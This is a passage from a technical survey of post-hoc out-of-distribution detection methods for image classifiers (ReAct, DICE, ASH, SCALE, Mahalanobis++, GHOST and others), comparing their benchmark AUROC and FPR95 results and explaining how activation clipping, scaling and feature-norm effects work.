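| On-off patterns | Up to one pattern per training image | At most 25.6 million bits |
| Nearest neighbours | One vector per training image | 25.6 million numbers |

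For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour method has to store about 2.7 billion numbers and the Mahalanobis distance about 6 million. COMBOOD stores everything the nearest-neighbour method does, plus a small table of extremes.

Running times are harder to compare because each paper uses its own hardware. Yahiaoui and colleagues needed 60 seconds to build their boxes for CIFAR-100, including 46 seconds to run the network. Scoring the test images took 0.8 seconds, plus 4 seconds to run the network. Rajasekaran and colleagues report an average of 5.4 milliseconds per image for COMBOOD with ImageNet, but they run its two parts in parallel and count only the slower one.

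### The same test for several methods

Yahiaoui and colleagues compare most of these methods on the same pretrained ResNet-18 networks and the same OOD images. The far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The near-OOD images come from TinyImageNet and whichever CIFAR dataset the network wasn't trained on. The values are AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
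|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.8% | 80.3% |
| Maximum logit | 91.1% | 87.5% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| OpenMax | 89.6% | 87.6% | 79.5% | 76.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final layer | 89.7% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 58.7% |
| Gram matrices | 71.7% | 58.7% | 73.4% | 51.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0% | 90.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Bounding boxes, weighted | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.7% | 80.0% |

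COMBOOD isn't in the table because Rajasekaran and colleagues report quite different figures for the Mahalanobis distance on the same datasets, so it isn't safe to rank the two papers' methods against each other.

Nearest neighbours and bounding boxes beat the maximum logit in three of the four columns, but the maximum logit is slightly ahead of both on near OOD images with CIFAR-100. Recording patterns therefore helps most clearly when the OOD images look very different from the known ones or when there are few known classes. With a hundred classes, the known images cover many more directions, so a novel image is more likely to lie close to one of them by chance.

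Gram matrices perform poorly on average, but their results vary widely between datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, they reach 95.6% on house numbers but only 46.4% on scenes, which is below chance. Gram matrices record which channels respond together, and this largely reflects texture. House numbers have a distinctive texture, while scenes share theirs with many known images.

Combining several layers in the Mahalanobis distance also has a surprising effect. Lee and colleagues found that extra layers helped, but here they lower the AUROC on house numbers from 91.2% to 66.6% with CIFAR-10. The two tests use different networks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the effect is reversed. Tuning may be the reason, because the method depends on how the layers are weighted. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on validation samples, and Sastry and Oore list the method among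 those that need OOD images for this step.

On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour method also does worse on near OOD images. In the ResNet-50 tested by Yahiaoui and colleagues, its AUROC on far OOD images is 90.2%, compared with 85.2% for the maximum softmax probability. On near OOD images, its AUROC is only 71.1%, compared with 76.0%. The weighted bounding boxes score higher on both, with 95.1% on far images and 78.6% on near ones. They do relatively better still in transformers. In ViT-B/16, they reach 82.3% on near OOD images, compared with 80.1% for the best earlier method in that comparison, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

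## Activation spikes and detectors that reshape activations

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, some final-layer units respond more strongly to unfamiliar images than they usually do to familiar ones, which seems to contradict the idea that unfamiliar images produce weak activations. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) plotted each unit's average activation for ImageNet photographs and for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet but varied widely for iNaturalist, with sharp peaks at some units. Because a logit is a weighted sum of activations, a peak at a unit with a large positive weight can give an unfamiliar image a high score.

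Some of this contrast may come from the variety of the images. The ImageNet averages cover a thousand classes, so a unit that responds only to flowers has a low average, whereas in a collection full of plants the same unit has a high one. A plot of ImageNet's own flowers might have peaks too. Sun and colleagues also found strong skew towards high values with scenes, textures and random noise, but averages per unit can't settle the matter. (Measurements that sort the activations within each image, described below, avoid this problem.)

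### Clipping the spikes

ReAct replaces every activation above a limit c with c and leaves the others alone:

$$\bar{z}_j = \min(z_j, c)$$

The method then computes the energy or another score from the clipped activations. Sun and colleagues set c to a percentile of the activations on known images. They tried seven percentiles, using random noise in place of real OOD images, and chose the 90th. The table gives averages over four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes.

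| Percentile | Limit c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clipping at the 90th percentile reduces the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%. The benefit varies a lot between datasets. On iNaturalist, FPR95 falls from 55.72% to 20.38%, but on Textures it falls only from 53.72% to 47.30%.

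Clipping activations too low is worse than not clipping them. With the threshold at the 65th percentile, FPR95 is 16 points higher than without ReAct, and at the 10th percentile the classifier is almost always wrong. The network can easily avoid the loss of accuracy by using the original activations to classify any image that the detector accepts, but the loss of detection is harder to avoid.

### A ten-unit example

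An image can have weaker activations overall and still have a higher peak. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| Image | Activations | Sum | Length | Sum after clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| OOD | 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 3.16 | 3 |

The OOD image's activations sum to half the known image's, and its **z** is shorter, but its highest activation is 3, compared with 2 for the known image. Clipping activations at 1 removes 30% of the known image's sum and 40% of the OOD image's.

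Clipping isn't really necessary for this pair, since the sums were already far apart, and it narrows the gap from 5 to 4. It matters more for an image with a larger spike. If the first activation of the OOD image were 8, its sum would be 10, the same as the known image's, and clipping would still reduce that sum to 3.

Clipping at 0.5 leaves sums of 3.5 and 2.5. Every active unit then has the same value, so the sum depends only on how many units are active, and the known image's strong responses no longer add more than weak ones.

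### Peaks and overall strength in the same network

The example would be more convincing if both quantities were measured on one real network. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) nearly do this in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sorted each image's activations by size and averaged them across images at each rank, so the first average is over the strongest unit of each image, whichever unit that is.

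In an ImageNet ResNet-50, OOD images from every dataset plotted produced stronger highest-ranked activations and weaker low-ranked activations than known images did. The energy score was still lower for OOD images, averaging 12.3 compared with 17.2 for known images.

They don't report the sum or the length of **z**, so their results don't show that the overall magnitude is also lower. Park and colleagues' L1 norm did little better than chance in their own ImageNet ResNet-50, which suggests the difference in the sum may be small. In some networks the overall norm is larger for unfamiliar images, as the next section describes.

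Guglielmo and Masana found the reverse pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with OOD images producing weaker high-ranked activations and stronger low-ranked ones. This agrees with Park and colleagues, who found more active units for OOD images in the same kind of network, and with Hassan and colleagues, who found that known images had higher maximum activations before pooling.

ReAct should have little to remove in that case. On CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana found that it lowered the energy score's AUROC from 90.0% to 89.3%. Sun and colleagues had found an increase from 93.6% to 94.3% with their own ResNet-18 and partly different OOD images. Both changes are small compared with the improvement on ImageNet.

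### Why clipping removes more from unfamiliar images

Sun and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple statistical model. They treat the activations of known images as draws from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, with negative values set to zero. If c is above zero, clipping lowers the average activation by

$$\sigma\,\phi(d) - (c-\mu)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(d)\bigr), \qquad d = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

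where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at d and Φ is the share of the curve below d.

With a centre of 0.5 and a limit of 1, doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 makes the reduction nearly five times as large, from 0.04 to 0.20. A long right tail also increases the reduction. Sun and colleagues use a lopsided curve for OOD images. Stretching its right half by 40% and shrinking its left half by 40% raises the reduction at a spread of 0.5 from 0.04 to 0.14.

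This explains why clipping removes more from OOD images, but not why their scores were lower before clipping. If both curves have a centre of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, the lopsided one has the higher average both before clipping (0.82 compared with 0.54) and after it (0.69 compared with 0.50). The model would need other differences between the two groups to reproduce the lower scores.

The proof is also weak in its step from activations to logits, which assumes that the weights of each class have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the weights can achieve this without changing the softmax probabilities. But this changes the energy score, because it adds a multiple of the summed activations to every logit. They say that their experiments didn't need this condition, and that ReAct also helped when they imposed it.

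### Is batch normalization the cause?

Batch normalization stores each unit's mean and standard deviation over the training images. At test time it subtracts the stored mean, divides by the stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Sun and colleagues suggest that the spikes arise because the stored mean and standard deviation don't match those of unfamiliar images.

Suppose a unit has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If an unfamiliar image produces a raw value of 4, the layer normalizes it to (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4. If the layer had instead estimated a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1 from similar unfamiliar images, the same raw value would become 0.5.

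In a test of this idea, re-estimating the stored values on a batch of OOD images made the unit averages nearly constant, as they are for known images. It also raised the energy score's AUROC over the four OOD datasets from 86.2% to 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct.

The test is less decisive than it looks. Batch normalization with a batch's own statistics gives every unit its intended mean, so re-estimation would even out the averages whatever had made them uneven. The high AUROC has a similar problem. Known and OOD images went through differently normalized networks, so someone had already sorted the images into the two groups that the detector was supposed to tell apart. (Sun and colleagues present the result as an upper bound, not as a usable method.)

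Networks with group or weight normalization give clearer evidence because they don't apply stored training averages to unfamiliar images. Group normalization computes its statistics from the test image itself, and weight normalization rescales the weights without using image statistics. Sun and colleagues still found more uneven activations for OOD images with both. ReAct reduced the average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalization and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalization.

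*Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) likewise found that OOD images produced more extreme activations in transformers with layer normalization, which also computes its statistics from the current image alone. Mismatched batch statistics therefore can't be the whole cause of the spikes, though they may well make them larger in ResNet-50. Another possible cause, which the filtering account allows for, is that an unfamiliar object matches a few filters by chance.

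### DICE: removing weights

Unlike ReAct, DICE limits the effect of unusual activations by changing the class weights rather than the activations. It keeps only the weights that contribute most, where a weight's contribution is the weight times its unit's average activation on known images. Dietterich and Guyer compared DICE with the maximum logit.

Sun and Li (2021) argue in *DICE* that the unimportant weights mostly add noise to the scores of OOD images. If 100 units contribute independently to a logit, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logit has a standard deviation of 1. Keeping only ten of them reduces it to about 0.32. The average score of known images should fall less, because the discarded weights contributed little to it.

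The mask is fixed in advance, so DICE can't respond to a spike in a particular image. A spike on a unit whose weight DICE keeps raises the logit as it would without DICE.

### ASH and SCALE: pruning and scaling

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduces ASH, which prunes the activations of each image separately:

1. Find a chosen percentile of the image's own activations.
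2. Set every activation at or below it to zero.
3. Adjust the activations that remain.

ASH has three versions. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations as they are, ASH-B replaces them all with one common value, and ASH-S multiplies them by eʳ, where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p} = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations above the percentile}}$$

This seems to be the opposite of ReAct, which lowers the strongest activations and leaves the weak ones unchanged. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, explain how both can work. They attribute the success of ASH-S to the multiplication and argue that the pruning hurts. Their own method, SCALE, uses the same r but skips the pruning and multiplies every activation by eʳ.

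In the ten-unit example, the three strongest activations of the known image add up to 6, so r is 10/6, or about 1.67. For the OOD image, the three strongest (including any two of the four activations of 0.5) add up to 4, so r is 5/4, or 1.25. The table gives the sums after each operation.

| Operation | Known image | OOD image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Clip at 1 (ReAct) | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
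| Keep the top three (ASH-P) | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Keep the top three and scale (ASH-S) | 31.8 | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| Scale everything (SCALE) | 52.9 | 17.5 | 3.0 |

Pruning leaves the spike in place, so it removes 40% of the known image's sum but only 20% of the OOD image's, which brings the two sums closer together. Scaling separates them further, because r is larger when the total is spread over many units and close to 1 when a few units account for most of it. A spike lowers r, so SCALE uses the same irregularity that ReAct removes as evidence that an input is OOD.

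The ratio r depends only on the relative sizes of the activations. If every activation halves, both sums halve and r stays the same. Their overall magnitude matters only afterwards, when SCALE multiplies the activations by eʳ and computes the energy.

SCALE multiplies all activations by the same positive number. If biases are negligible, this preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class does not change. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet test, accuracy stayed at 76.18% with SCALE and fell to 75.51% with ASH-S.

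They also used the factor in training, fine-tuning the ResNet-50 for ten more epochs and giving images with a larger r more influence on the class weights. This raised SCALE's AUROC on near OOD images from 81.4% to 84.0%. Ten extra epochs of ordinary training gave 82.7%, so about half of the gain came from training longer.

### When the explanation fails

Xu and colleagues prove that r tends to be larger for known images than for OOD ones for some range of percentiles. They assume that the activations follow bell curves with negative values set to zero, and that the average divided by the spread is higher for known images.

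Guglielmo and Masana checked the second condition in four standard test settings and found that it failed in three. In those three, OOD images had the larger r at most percentiles, so by the same reasoning pruning should help and scaling should hurt. The next table gives the AUROC in the same four settings, averaged over near and far OOD images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Known data | Network | Energy | ASH-P | SCALE |
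|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 85.4% | 90.4% |

SCALE clearly hurts detection on CIFAR-10, but it beats pruning in the other three settings. At least two of those violate the condition, so the condition poorly predicts which method works better. Pruning alone slightly improves the energy score in three settings, although Xu and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, it only made detection worse. Guglielmo and Masana report each method at its best percentile, which may explain some of the difference, since r can favour known images at one percentile and OOD images at another.

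### Giving every image the same activation values

Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift, goes further than clipping or pruning by replacing every activation. It first averages the sorted activations of known images to get a typical value for each rank. For a new image, it replaces the highest activation with the typical highest value, the second-highest with the typical second-highest value, and so on down to the lowest. It then computes the energy score from these replacements.

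After this step, every image has the same set of activation values, so the activation vectors all have the same sum and length. They differ only in which units get which values. In the ten-unit example, the spike of 3 and the known image's strongest activation of 2 would become the same number.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, this raises the energy score's AUROC from 84.0% to 86.6%. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC barely changes, from 90.0% to 90.2%. So in these networks, the order of the units is enough to match or beat the original energy score, without their magnitudes.

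The improvement on ImageNet comes from reducing the spread of scores within each group. The standard deviation of the energy falls from 4.4 to 3.1 for known images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, so the two groups overlap less, even though the difference between their average energies shrinks from 4.9 to 4.4. Clipping probably works in a similar way. When Guglielmo and Masana lowered only the activations above the typical value for their rank, AUROC rose by 2.0 points. Raising only those below it gave 2.2 points, and doing both gave 2.9, so spikes are only part of what the method corrects.

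### Results on a common benchmark

The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* tests nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, with fixed sets of near and far OOD images. Xu and colleagues used it to compare the energy score with three of the reshaping methods in a ResNet-50.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 68.6% | 38.4% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 66.8% | 26.3% |
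| ASH-S | 79.6% | 96.5% | 62.0% | 16.9% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 59.8% | 16.5% |

Reshaping activations more than halves FPR95 for far OOD images, but even SCALE mistakes about three in five near OOD images for in-distribution ones. This comparison doesn't include DICE. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, DICE did slightly worse than the energy score on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 82.3% compared with the energy score's 90.0%.

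These results come from a network whose final activations are never negative. Many newer networks have no ReLU at that point, which can make the ratio r unreliable. For example, activations of 3, 1, −1 and −2 add up to 1. If only the 3 is above the percentile, r is 1/3, although the activations are strong. Other combinations make r negative.

The method that Kim and colleagues propose computes the ratio from absolute values instead. The same activations then have a total size of 7, and r is 7/3. The method also looks at how the activations combine in the winning logit. It adds up the contributions that raise this logit, C₊, and the sizes of those that lower it, C₋. The share that lowers it, which Kim and colleagues call anti-coherence, reduces the scaling factor:

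$$r_{\text{anti}} = r_{\text{abs}} - \lambda\,\frac{C_-}{C_+ + C_-}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the reduction. Suppose the invented network classified the horse with the cart as a dog. The fur contributes 2 to the dog logit and the wheels contribute −1.5, so the anti-coherence is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. With λ at 3, this divides the final scale by about 3.6. The dog photograph activates no unit that lowers the dog logit, so its anti-coherence is zero.

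A negative activation can also count as evidence against a class if its weight for that class is positive. The measure therefore includes some missing features as well as some unexpectedly present ones.

Kim and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks under the rules of *OpenOOD v1.5*. The table shows five of them, with AUROC averaged over two near and three far OOD datasets. The first three are convolutional and the last two are transformers.

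| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B1 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.2% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Energy | 83.7% | 57.6% | 66.6% | 64.2% | 72.1% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 80.1% | 77.7% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| ASH-S | 89.5% | 26.6% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| SCALE | 90.2% | 64.3% | 50.8% | 63.6% | 68.3% |
| SCALE with absolute values | 90.2% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 77.5% | 81.6% |
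| Anti-coherence scaling | 90.7% | 86.3% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.9% |

ASH-S is the third-best method for ResNet-50 in the table (counting the two identical SCALE scores once), but it ranks images worse than chance in all four other networks. Two of those four are convolutional, so the failure isn't specific to transformers. Using absolute values restores most of SCALE's lost performance, and anti-coherence adds several more points in ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

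In ResNet-50, where no activation is negative, anti-coherence adds only 0.4 points. That fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that evidence against the winning class accounts for little of the drop in its logit. But on CIFAR-10, the new method raises SCALE's AUROC from 86.2% to 91.6% in a ResNet-18 that also has no negative activations. On CIFAR-100, the method lowers SCALE's AUROC from 80.6% to 79.4%, slightly below that of the plain energy score. Kim and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few training images per class to produce good features, but they don't test this.

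Detectors that store records of the training data still do better in many of the networks with negative activations. In ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance reaches 86.8%, compared with 82.9% for anti-coherence scaling. In ResNet-50, anti-coherence scaling does better, at 90.7% compared with 66.6% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Choosing a threshold for a new network

A clipping limit such as 1.00 affects networks differently because their activations differ in scale. Setting the limit at a percentile adjusts for scale but not for the shape of the distribution. Kim and colleagues chose the settings for each network separately, and the best values differed considerably.

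| Network | ReAct percentile | SCALE percentile | Anti-coherence percentile and λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95 | 85 | 90 and 3 |
| ResNet-101 | 95 | 85 | 90 and 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 | 85 | 95 and 8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 90 | 95 | 90 and 12 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 95 | 65 | 95 and 8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90 | 65 | 95 and 12 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99 | 65 | 50 and 12 |

The two large ResNets share all their settings, and SCALE's 85th percentile also works for MobileNetV2, whose activations, like theirs, are never negative. There is little reason to expect settings to transfer to other networks. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has the same kind of final layer, but ReAct works best on it at the 99th percentile, which clips almost nothing. This would make sense if OOD images have lower activation peaks than known images in that network.

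Kim and colleagues tried no SCALE percentile below 65 and no λ above 12. Several of the selected values lie at the edge of the search range, so better settings may exist outside it. A poor choice of λ also lowers AUROC more in some networks than in others. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, AUROC changes only gradually once λ is large enough, but in EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2 it peaks at a moderate λ and then declines, most of all on textures.

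Anti-coherence scaling needs no training data, but Kim and colleagues chose its settings on a validation set that included OOD images. An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar images to expect can't tune it that way. Sun and colleagues used random noise instead of real OOD images, though noise may be a poor substitute for near-OOD images. Ranked Activation Shift has no threshold to choose and needs only a few known images to improve on the energy score. It has the lowest FPR95 in seven of Guglielmo and Masana's eight combinations of dataset and network. The exception is ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where its FPR95 is 40.9%, compared with 34.0% for tuned SCALE.

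## Networks in which unfamiliar images activate more strongly

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that unfamiliar images often have a longer activation vector **z** than familiar ones. A detector that rejects images with a short **z** relies on the opposite. They plotted the length of **z** for ImageNet photographs and OOD images in a range of ImageNet networks. The photographs in NINCO, which contain no ImageNet objects, often had a longer **z** than the ImageNet photographs. This happened in networks with and without pretraining on larger collections. Noise images, by contrast, had a fairly short **z** in most of the networks.

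The reversal isn't universal. Müller and Hein report that in SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, many NINCO images had a comparatively short **z**.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of PostMax, a 2024 detector, also observed longer feature vectors for unknown images than for known ones on large-scale data. The paper doesn't specify which networks showed this. When van den Bergh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on parts of ImageNet with the usual cross-entropy loss, the unknown images had a shorter **z**, as the simple account predicts. So whether unknown images have longer or shorter feature vectors than known ones can differ even among networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

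Müller and Hein conclude that their result violates an assumption of the negative-aware norm. That doesn't quite follow, because the negative-aware norm also depends on how many units are active. An image can have a longer **z** and still have a lower average activation per active unit.

### Dividing the logit by its length

PostMax divides every logit by the length of **z**. Without biases, this leaves only the length of the class weight vector and the cosine:

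$$\frac{\ell_i}{\|\mathbf{z}\|} = \|\mathbf{w}_i\| \cos\theta_i$$

Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, and an OOD image has a long **z** that fits no class well.

| Image | Length of **z** | Largest cosine | Largest logit | Logit divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| OOD | 16 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The maximum logit ranks the OOD image as more familiar, and the division corrects the order. PostMax then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, another standard curve for extreme values, to the divided logits of correctly classified training images. This curve converts a new image's divided logit into a probability that the image is known.

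The division removes the effect of the length but doesn't reverse it, so PostMax can also work when unfamiliar images have the shorter **z**, provided their cosines are lower too. Good results from PostMax are therefore not evidence that a network's norms are reversed. In van den Bergh and colleagues' cross-entropy networks, PostMax had an AUROC of 88.2% on a test of medium difficulty, compared with 87.8% for the maximum logit. On an easier test it was slightly worse, at 98.0% compared with 98.5%. They add 1 to the length before dividing, because dividing by a length below 1 would raise the logit.

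### Why varying lengths mislead the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the length of **z** directly, but it works poorly when lengths vary a lot. Its shared covariance matrix assumes that every class has the same spread around its average. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, the length of **z** would stay close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}) + \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|^2}$$

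where the trace tr(**Σ**) is the total variance over all features. Müller and Hein drew simulated features from the fitted distributions for SwinV2-B, and their lengths hardly varied within a class. The real training features varied far more, both within and between classes, and some were much longer than the model allows.

Suppose, in one dimension, that dog activations have a standard deviation of 1 and truck activations have a standard deviation of 3. With equally many of each, the shared standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. An OOD image 4 units from the dog average is 4 of the dogs' standard deviations away, but only 1.8 of the shared ones. A truck photograph 5 units from the truck average is 1.7 of the trucks' standard deviations away, but 2.2 of the shared ones. A detector that uses the shared standard deviation therefore ranks the OOD image as more familiar than the truck.

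In SwinV2-B, images with a short **z** had small distances whether they were known or OOD, so the detector accepted both. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for a ViT-B/16 in which the length of **z** varied little. That ViT was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of augmentation and regularization. Detection was worse with SwinV2-B even though it is the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% compared with 84.5%.

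### Shrinking the out-of-distribution features

Müller and Hein tested the effect of length on its own by multiplying the final-layer activations of the OOD images in a SwinV2 network by a factor α, while keeping those of the known images unchanged. The direction of each **z** stayed the same, so any change in detection came from the length.

| Factor α | OOD images that the detector accepts |
|---|---|
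| 2 | None |
| About 0.5 | All |
| 0 | All |

A factor of zero turns every OOD image into the zero vector, with no active units, and the detector still accepts it as a known image.

The number of features helps to explain this. The squared distance of the training images from their own class averages has a mean of exactly *d*, the number of features, because averaging it gives the trace of **Σ**⁻¹**Σ**. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so a typical training image has a squared distance of around 1,024. The squared distance of the zero vector from class c is

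$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{\top} \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} \boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

If the squared Mahalanobis distance from the zero vector to even one class mean is below 1,024, the zero vector is rated more typical than the average training image. A training image usually differs slightly from its class mean in each of 1,024 directions, and these differences then add up to more than the distance from the mean to the zero vector.

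This weakness affects real inputs, since plain images often produce weak activations throughout a network. Müller and Hein used 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a detector as failing on a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 sets in a ConvNeXtV2, 10 in a SwinV2 and 14 in a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

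### Scaling every vector to length one

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each **z** by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance matrix and the distance. It did not fail on any of the 17 sets in any of the three networks.

Scaling helps because classes with longer vectors also tend to have a larger spread. If dog vectors have an average length of 5 and a sideways spread of 1, and truck vectors have an average length of 15 and a spread of 3, both spreads become about 0.2 after scaling. One covariance matrix can then describe both classes. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes differed from the shared variances, with zero meaning perfect agreement. Scaling lowered this measure from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B but left it at 0.05 in the augreg ViT, where the variances already agreed closely.

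The table gives the FPR95 on NINCO with ImageNet as the known data. All the networks listed except ResNet-50 were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Type | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Convolutional | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| SwinV2-B | Transformer | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | Transformer | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | Transformer | 31.3% | 35.7% |
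| Average of 44 networks | Both | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Scaling lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets in 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were two augreg transformers and one ResNet-50. In that ResNet-50, scaling improved the FPR95 on near OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened it on far ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. The length of **z** evidently still helped to identify the far images, so discarding it can make detection worse in some networks.

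### Deviations in both directions

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, in *GHOST* (2025), keep the logit but reduce it when the activations are unusual for the predicted class, whether they are too weak or too strong. For each class k, the method stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature over the correctly classified training images. It then adds up how many standard deviations each feature of a new image lies from its mean, and divides the largest logit by the total:

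$$s = \sum_{j} \frac{|z_j - \mu_{k,j}|}{\sigma_{k,j}}, \qquad \text{GHOST score} = \frac{\ell_k}{s}$$

Suppose a class has two features with means of 4 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, and its weight vector is (0.8, 0.6).

| Image | **z** | Logit | Logit divided by length | Total deviation | GHOST score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4.5, 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 5.1 |
| OOD, weak | 2, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
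| OOD, strong | 8, 6 | 10 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.4 |

The maximum logit detects only the weak OOD image. Dividing by the length detects neither image, because both have feature vectors that point exactly along the class average. The GHOST score is low for both, so an engineer can use it without knowing whether OOD images have larger or smaller norms than familiar ones.

GHOST uses separate standard deviations for each class, which avoids relying on a covariance matrix that fits some classes badly. However, it treats the features as independent. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't reflect that a strong muzzle feature with a weak fur feature is rarer than both being strong.

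On NINCO, GHOST had an AUROC of 89% with ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network, compared with 83% for the maximum softmax probability and 82% for the maximum logit. With MAE-H, a vision transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, the AUROCs were 91%, 83% and 79%, respectively.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether features follow a Gaussian distribution within each class. A standard normality test rejected this for 3.1% of the distributions in ConvNeXtV2-H, 2.8% in MAE-H and 8.3% in DenseNet-121. They consider the first two figures consistent with a 95% confidence level, and take the third as a sign that the assumption doesn't hold for every class in every network. But they also used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false rejection. If the correction covers all the tests together, 3% is far too many rejections to be false alarms, so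 some distributions in the first two networks aren't Gaussian either. Müller and Hein found long tails in SwinV2-B and DeiT3 when they pooled over a million training images. Pooling makes rare extreme values easier to see, but it also mixes classes with different spreads. GHOST's ranking of images may work even if the Gaussian fit is imperfect, since the ranking only requires OOD images to deviate more than known ones.

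### Magnitude collapse

Training can also shorten **z** for known images. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse and trace it to the Objectosphere loss and Outlier Exposure, which both push sample unknowns towards a short **z**. If some sample unknowns look like a known class, the network can't shorten **z** for them without also shortening it for that class. The known class then moves towards the origin, where it overlaps with the unknowns and with other known classes.

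The effect also appeared in an experiment with handwritten characters, which used digits as the known classes and the letters a to m as the sample unknowns. The letters "i" and "l" resemble the digit 1. With ordinary training, the network accepted and correctly classified between 94.1% and 97.6% of the 1s, depending on the score. With the Objectosphere loss, this fell to between 58.1% and 88.7%, while digits other than 1 and 9 stayed above 97%. The digit 9 resembles "g" and "q", and its features also moved towards the origin. However, the network recognised 9s slightly better than with ordinary training, so a shorter **z** doesn't always make a class harder to recognise.

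The main tests used three parts of ImageNet, with the known classes, sample unknowns and test unknowns becoming more similar from one part to the next. Known classes with a shorter average **z** tended to have a smaller share of their images accepted and correctly classified. On the hardest part, average length accounted for up to 38% of the variation between classes in networks trained with these two losses.

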